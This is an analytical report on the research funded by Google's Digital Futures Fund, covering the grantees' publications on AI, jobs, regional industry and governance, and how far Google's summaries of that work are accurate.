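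In that commentary, *AI in the Global South*, Okolo (2023) described AI projects that diagnose crop diseases in East Africa and interpret fetal ultrasounds in Zambia. But only 36% of Africans were online in 2021, and only about 30% of people in rural sub-Saharan Africa had electricity, compared with 98% in rural South Asia. Okolo wanted governments to train local researchers and teach digital skills in schools. She also wanted the countries that dominate AI policy to include the Global South in their talks, and suggested investing in cloud computing that does not depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

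Google's summary of the research it funded includes similar points about infrastructure, local talent and digital skills in schools, but not the advice about cloud computing. The commentary may well have been one of the summary's sources, although the list includes only the webinar.

Google is a "general, unrestricted" donor to Brookings, according to Okolo's disclosure note, so its money was not tied to a particular project. If the Digital Futures grant was also unrestricted, Brookings could have spent it on almost anything, and Google could reasonably describe a wide range of Brookings work as supported. That would also explain why the publications do not credit a specific grant. But the note might refer only to Google's corporate donations, which Brookings listed separately from Google.org's.

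Google also quotes a proposal to spread AI's benefits more widely across the US through local, state and federal programmes. These would distribute AI research to more places, widen access to computing power and data, train workers, and help new AI centres grow. The proposal addresses a real problem, since skilled workers and investors tend to go where an industry is already strong.

The listed Brookings report closest to this subject, *Financing transformation* (2024), is about regional industry in general. It examines what happens when a federal programme starts a regional project without enough money to finish it. Congress authorised $10 billion for regional Tech Hubs but provided only $500 million. As a result, five to ten regions could expect $40 million to $70 million each, instead of the 20 grants of more than $500 million originally planned. The history of North Carolina's Research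 Triangle suggests that a region might need $700 million or more over ten years.

The report finds problems with most other sources of money. Universities expect to receive grants rather than give them, many companies no longer have strong local ties, and foundations often prefer starting a project to continuing someone else's. States look more promising, and a related federal programme had attracted $297 million in non-federal matching funds. These lessons could help a region that wants an AI industry, but most of the examples come from fields such as medicine and energy.

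The last Brookings entry, "Putting technology to work for inclusive prosperity", is dated 15 July 2024. It is probably the panel described in Brookings' *Technology for inclusive prosperity*, held on 15 July to discuss a new book on growth, work and inequality in the digital economy. The book's editors warned in Brookings' *Turning technology into a catalyst for shared prosperity* that rising inequality could weaken trust in democratic government. Support for the panel would not mean that Google had paid for the book.

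### MIT on AI at work

For MIT Work of the Future, Google lists the launch of a working group on generative AI, dated 28 March 2024. Google later wrote in *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* that the Digital Futures Project supported work by Ben Armstrong and Julie Shah of MIT ("Julia" in the post) on how firms can encourage uses of AI that benefit both workers and employers. They found the most success where AI reduced drudgery, helped people learn and encouraged them to work together.

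That is a clearer link than Google gives for most of Brookings's work, because it names the researchers, the question and the answer. But Google's one-sentence summary omits what counted as success and how many firms took part. A tool might make a job less tedious and still lead the employer to hire fewer people, so the finding is useful to managers introducing AI but on its own gives little idea of how AI will affect employment.

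MIT has other connections with Google. Its FutureTech group co-hosted the forum with the company, and the MIT economist David Autor is a visiting fellow in Google's separate AI and economy research programme. An acknowledgement of Google in an MIT paper may therefore have nothing to do with the Digital Futures Fund.

### The Leadership Conference Education Fund and SeedAI

Google's lists of security and economic research include nothing by the Leadership Conference Education Fund or SeedAI. The money could plausibly have gone to the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and to the public AI events SeedAI runs around the country, but Gosselink's announcement does not connect the grants to either.

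It is unclear how civil rights fit into the fund's plans. Gosselink listed fairness and bias among the concerns that AI raises, but did not include them in her research questions. Johnson's 2026 summary of the first grantees' work does not mention discrimination either. A civil rights group might study whether automated hiring tools treat applicants unfairly, and recommend rules that would bind companies like Google. Because Gosselink promised to support "a range of perspectives", knowing what Google agreed to fund at the Leadership Conference would be especially useful.

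## Grantees added after the first ten

Google has named 14 more recipients in three announcements since the first ten. Thirteen were new to the fund, and the other, CSIS, received its second grant in 2026. Google has also said that the fund supports groups in Asia-Pacific, but it did not name them.

Google posted its lists of supported economic and security research in December 2024. A dash in the table means that the recipient is on neither list. A dash is expected for the 2026 grantees because the lists were posted before their grants.

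| Announced | Recipient | Country or region | Stated project | Credited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Fondation Nationale des Sciences Politiques | France | None given | – |
| Nov 2023 | Das Progressive Zentrum | Germany | None given | Essay on a good future with AI |
| Nov 2023 | CEPS | Belgium | Map Europe's AI industry and the skills it needs (stated by CEPS) | Paper on AI and jobs, data platform, foresight report |
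| Nov 2023 | OdiseIA | Spain, with a wider European network | None given | cAIre, a project on AI and vulnerable groups |
| Late 2023 | African Leadership University Foundation | Sub-Saharan Africa | Explore AI's use against poverty, hunger and disease; propose rules to limit its risks; study its effects on equality and opportunity | – |
| Late 2023 | Startup Nation Policy Institute | Israel | Find the industries where AI could bring most growth; recommend policies | – |
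| Late 2023 | Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government | United Arab Emirates | Review AI policy in the Middle East and North Africa; propose directions for responsible adoption | – |
| Late 2023 | VoteLGBT | Brazil | Explain how AI can help identify and fight political violence against LGBT people | – |
| Late 2023 | Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo | Brazil | Study the governance of AI in Brazil and its use by business | – |
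| Late 2023 | Wilson Center | US, for Latin America | Investigate how AI can raise growth; suggest policies to promote its adoption | – |
| Apr 2026 | American Compass | US | None given | – |
| Apr 2026 | CSIS | US | None given | – |
| Apr 2026 | Urban Institute | US | None given | – |
| Apr 2026 | CENIA | Chile | None given | – |

### CEPS on AI and jobs

Walker gave the four European grantees a shared set of questions about AI's effect on work, ways to "turbo-charge" European innovation, research on responsible AI, and how to spread AI's benefits while protecting vulnerable groups. CEPS took up the first two. On its project page, *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*, CEPS promises an atlas of AI in the EU, data on jobs and industries to show which skills workers will need, and workshops, podcasts and round tables for the public. It names the funder as "Google Foundation" and lists five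 staff, including Andrea Renda, CEPS's research director.

The most substantial paper from the European round, *AI at work* (Nurski, 2024), is about how employers use AI. Nurski argues that the common view that AI will change jobs without abolishing them leaves out the way employers organise work. That view is based on estimates of AI's effect on employment by economists at the IMF, the OECD and elsewhere, who split each occupation into tasks and scored how many of them AI could do. They found few occupations that AI could take over completely, and Nurski accepts this as a starting point.

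Whether AI automates a task or helps with it depends on how finely you divide the task. Suppose a report takes an hour to draft and an hour to edit. If AI produces the draft in seconds, the writer can finish about twice as many reports in a day. In most studies, this would count as AI assisting the writing, but AI has also automated the drafting, and someone employed only to draft would have nothing left to do. A worker's exposure to AI therefore depends on which tasks the employer combines into one job, which varies among people with the same job title.

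Nurski also reviewed experiments in which AI assistants raised output in coding, writing, customer service and consulting by 10% or more. Less experienced workers gained most, probably because the models had learned from the work of experts. Consultants did better with AI on a creative task but not on an analytical one. The experiments measured people who already had the work to do, so they don't show whether AI will open skilled jobs to more people. Some economists conclude that it will, and they may be right, but an employer whose novices become more productive could hire more of them or fewer.

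The paper then discusses AI that manages workers. Software can plan shifts, give instructions and assign rides to drivers, and its effect on workers depends largely on how much freedom it leaves them. If a language model writes up a radiologist's findings for a surgeon, the surgeon still decides what to do. A system that dictates each step through a headset leaves much less room for judgement, and the research Nurski cites finds that such directive uses tend to make jobs worse. AI that screens job applicants or recommends promotions carries a different risk, because a system trained on a company's past decisions will learn the company's prejudices. Nurski adds that this can also expose discrimination that was previously hard to see.

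Her last argument is about productivity. When 19th-century factory owners replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place, they gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work, which led to the first assembly lines in 1913. Nurski thinks companies are at a similar early stage with AI. Her example of a better approach comes from industrial maintenance, where a company could build a robot to repair broken machines but gains more by using AI to predict a breakdown so that a technician can prevent it.

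Google quotes this last part of the paper on its economic opportunity page, including the hopeful line that new processes can "generate new human tasks along the way". It does not quote the warnings about discrimination or about harder, less independent work. Nurski wanted workers to have more say when employers introduce AI. She noted that the EU's rules on consulting workers about the algorithms that manage them cover only platform work, and she approved of the EU AI Act's requirement for representative data in hiring systems. She also wanted public money for experiments that change technology and working practices together.

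None of this resembles the papers opposing antitrust action that drew criticism of CEPS in the past. But most of the duties in question would fall on employers and companies that sell hiring software, so the paper is weak evidence of what CEPS would write about rules for Google.

Parts of it are also out of date. Nurski wrote in mid-2024 that generative AI had so far mainly supported people and had not automated whole tasks. That is no longer true, because AI agents now complete long pieces of work by themselves. Her points about management and redesign hold up better, since they depend less on what the models can do.

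### The data platform and the foresight report

CEPS built the promised atlas as a public website, AI World, and launched it on 11 December 2024. On its event page, *Official launch of AI World*, CEPS says the site came from one of its projects "with support from Google.org". Google's pages listing the research it supported have the same date, which is probably why they don't include AI World.

The site covers patents, investment, scientific work, regulation and the uses of AI in particular industries. CEPS's pages give different figures for its size. The event page gives more than 200 countries and 1,800 cities, while CEPS's *Why AI World is providing the key insights* (2024) gives more than 190 locations, 160 sectors and over a thousand regulations. CEPS wanted policymakers to use the site to compare their region with others and find partners, and planned to add forecasts of the skills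 employers will need. A resource like this can be more useful than another policy paper, provided someone keeps it up to date after the grant ends.

The project's foresight report came out in November 2025. Aires, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, worked with 21 experts to imagine how AI might change European innovation and jobs by 2045. The group then used backcasting, which means starting from a future and working back to the decisions that would lead there, much as Aspen's group had done with its "good place". They arrived at two futures:

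- Countries coordinate on AI, markets lead, and both growth and automation accelerate.
- The world is divided, governments lead, and innovation is slower but centred on people.

The experts' main conclusion was that Europe's competitiveness will depend less on the speed of its technology than on its institutions' ability to govern AI legitimately, share the gains fairly and check the social results. Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026), two of the report's eight authors, summarised it for a finance forum in *Through the silicon crystal ball*. They again named good public purchasing, worker participation and policy that adapts to evidence as the foundations in either future.

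A recommendation that works in two very different futures is more useful than one that depends on a particular forecast being right. But each of the experts' two futures combines features that need not occur together. They leave out the possibility that a divided world could also automate very quickly, as countries race each other, and that international coordination could produce AI centred on people. Researchers who study institutions were also fairly likely to reach this conclusion.

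### Germany, Spain and France

Das Progressive Zentrum, a Berlin think tank, produced something closer to advocacy, an essay by Thomas Ramge, a writer on technology and economics, which Google dates to July 2024. *What does a good future with AI look like?* describes how Germany could be using AI well by 2030 in business, schools, hospitals and public administration, and discusses who would have to do what to get there. Ramge set out to counter German scepticism and create a "desire for a good future" with AI. He admitted that he had no cure for the slow adoption of digital technology in Germany, where sensible plans often fail in practice.

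The think tank commissioned the polling company Civey to survey 5,000 people, and 23% believed AI would improve their lives. It treats this as evidence of pessimism. That may be right, but the other 77% could include many people who expect no change or don't know.

Ramge's message is close to Google's. When Walker announced the European grants, he said that "the biggest risk may be missing out on AI's potential". Google may well have chosen a group that already agreed. The essay states its purpose so openly that it is unlikely to mislead anyone, but it argues for optimism without testing whether optimism is justified. The think tank's page for the essay does not name a funder, so the link to the fund depends on Google's list.

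OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory of AI's social and ethical effects, worked on the last of Walker's questions, about vulnerable groups. Google's list has a March 2024 entry for its cAIre project, but the entry's title describes a programme of work on governance, jobs and European collaboration, not a finding. Economist & Jurist's *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en grupos vulnerables* concerns a worldwide analysis of court decisions on AI and vulnerable groups, which formed part of cAIre in December 2024. Court cases are a good way to find out what has gone wrong, but they leave out people who never learn that an algorithm rejected them or who cannot afford to sue.

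OdiseIA has also run hackathons with Google.org or Google as a partner. Fundación Pablo VI, the Spanish foundation that helped organise them, says the winner of the first was a tool that puts official language into plain words. Another prize went to an assistant that guides migrants through paperwork. The foundation says about 40 teams reached the final stage in 2026, and the nine winners were to receive training and advice. The organisers do not mention cAIre or the Digital Futures Fund, and building prototypes is quite different from policy research, so Google may have paid for the hackathons separately.

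The French grantee, the Fondation Nationale des Sciences Politiques, is the foundation that oversees the university Sciences Po. Walker did not say which of his four questions it would study.

### Six projects in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America

The next round is the only one for which Google described each recipient's project, so it best shows which questions the company was willing to fund. Google's *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America* introduces the projects as being about how AI can "unlock local growth opportunities". Two fit that description closely. The Startup Nation Policy Institute was to identify the Israeli industries with the most potential for growth through AI, and the Wilson Center was to suggest policies that would promote AI in Latin America.

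The two university projects, in Dubai and São Paulo, leave more room for criticism. A review of how Brazil governs AI could conclude that the country needs stricter rules or fewer rules. The African Leadership University Foundation had the broadest task, which was to study AI's benefits, risks and effects on equality across a whole region. That is a lot for one grant, and it is hard to judge how thorough the work could be without knowing the grant's size.

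VoteLGBT's project is the most specific. It treats AI as a tool for detecting political violence, which might mean searching large numbers of posts for threats against candidates. Google's description does not mention whether AI also helps people produce and spread such threats. VoteLGBT was free to raise that question, but the description shows that a worthwhile, independent project can still start from AI's benefits.

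Google also wrote that "local researchers in each country should lead the way". Five of the six recipients fit that principle reasonably well. The exception is the Wilson Center, which is in Washington. A Latin American institution would have been a more natural choice for a study of Latin American growth. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the center to cut its work to the minimum the law requires, which would have put the study in serious difficulty if it was still under way.

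### Asia-Pacific

The evidence for grants in Asia-Pacific is one sentence in a post about a different fund. *The AI Opportunity Fund to build an AI-ready workforce in Asia-Pacific* (Beaumont, 2024), by Google's president for the region, announces $15 million to train workers and job-seekers in AI skills. It also says that the Digital Futures Fund is supporting "think tanks, nonprofits, and academics" to study AI's opportunities and risks, but does not name the groups, their countries or their projects.

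The training money is separate from the Digital Futures Fund, though the two are easy to confuse, especially as the fund grew by the same amount, $15 million, in 2026. AVPN, a network of social investors, distributes the training grants with local partners, and the grants pay for courses.

### The 2026 round and its new themes

In April 2026 Johnson replaced the 2023 questions with three themes. Under the theme of work and the economy, researchers will study labour markets, changes in manufacturing and healthcare, and the policies that would give workers the most opportunity. Manufacturing and healthcare are new topics, and the 2023 question about how governments could use AI to boost productivity and economic growth no longer appears.

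Security and governance are now a single theme, and its question about security is narrower. In 2023, Gosselink asked how AI would affect global security, which could include weapons, espionage and conflict between states. Johnson asks how AI can improve the security of important institutions and businesses. A study of how AI might harm international stability would have fitted the old question better, though it could still come under the theme's other aim, frameworks for responsible innovation.

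The third theme, innovation and infrastructure, changes the programme most. It covers the infrastructure and energy needed for "AI leadership" and how both contribute to national competitiveness. Walker's European questions had already included innovation, and Google's 2024 summary of the research had called for investment in infrastructure because much of the world lacked data centres or internet connections. The 2026 theme is instead about how leading countries can power their AI industries.

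Google has a great deal of money at stake in the answer. It says in its post on the AI for the Economy Forum that it has invested tens of billions of dollars in US technical infrastructure, research and energy capacity. The theme is also worded so that AI leadership is the goal and the question is what it will require. A researcher could still use the grant to study who should pay for new power lines, or whether data centres raise household electricity bills. Those questions matter at least as much to the public, but Johnson's description does not mention them.

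Johnson named four recipients and called them "a few" of the new group. American Compass is a conservative think tank that wants the government to help rebuild American industry. The Urban Institute, in Washington, studies social and economic policy, and CENIA is Chile's national centre for AI. The fourth is CSIS, and the purpose of its first grant is still not public. CSIS works on defence, technology and energy, so its second grant could fall under any of the three themes.

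The forum post mentions Google.org's support for a "global cohort of research institutions" and describes their subjects in almost the same words as Johnson's theme on work and the economy. This is probably the same group, but the post doesn't name the institutions. In the same post, Google announced separate funding for individual researchers, along with cloud computing credits.

Most of the work from the 2026 round would appear in 2027 and 2028 if it follows the schedule of the European grants. CEPS published *AI at work* seven months after Walker's announcement, the data platform after a year and the foresight report after almost two years.
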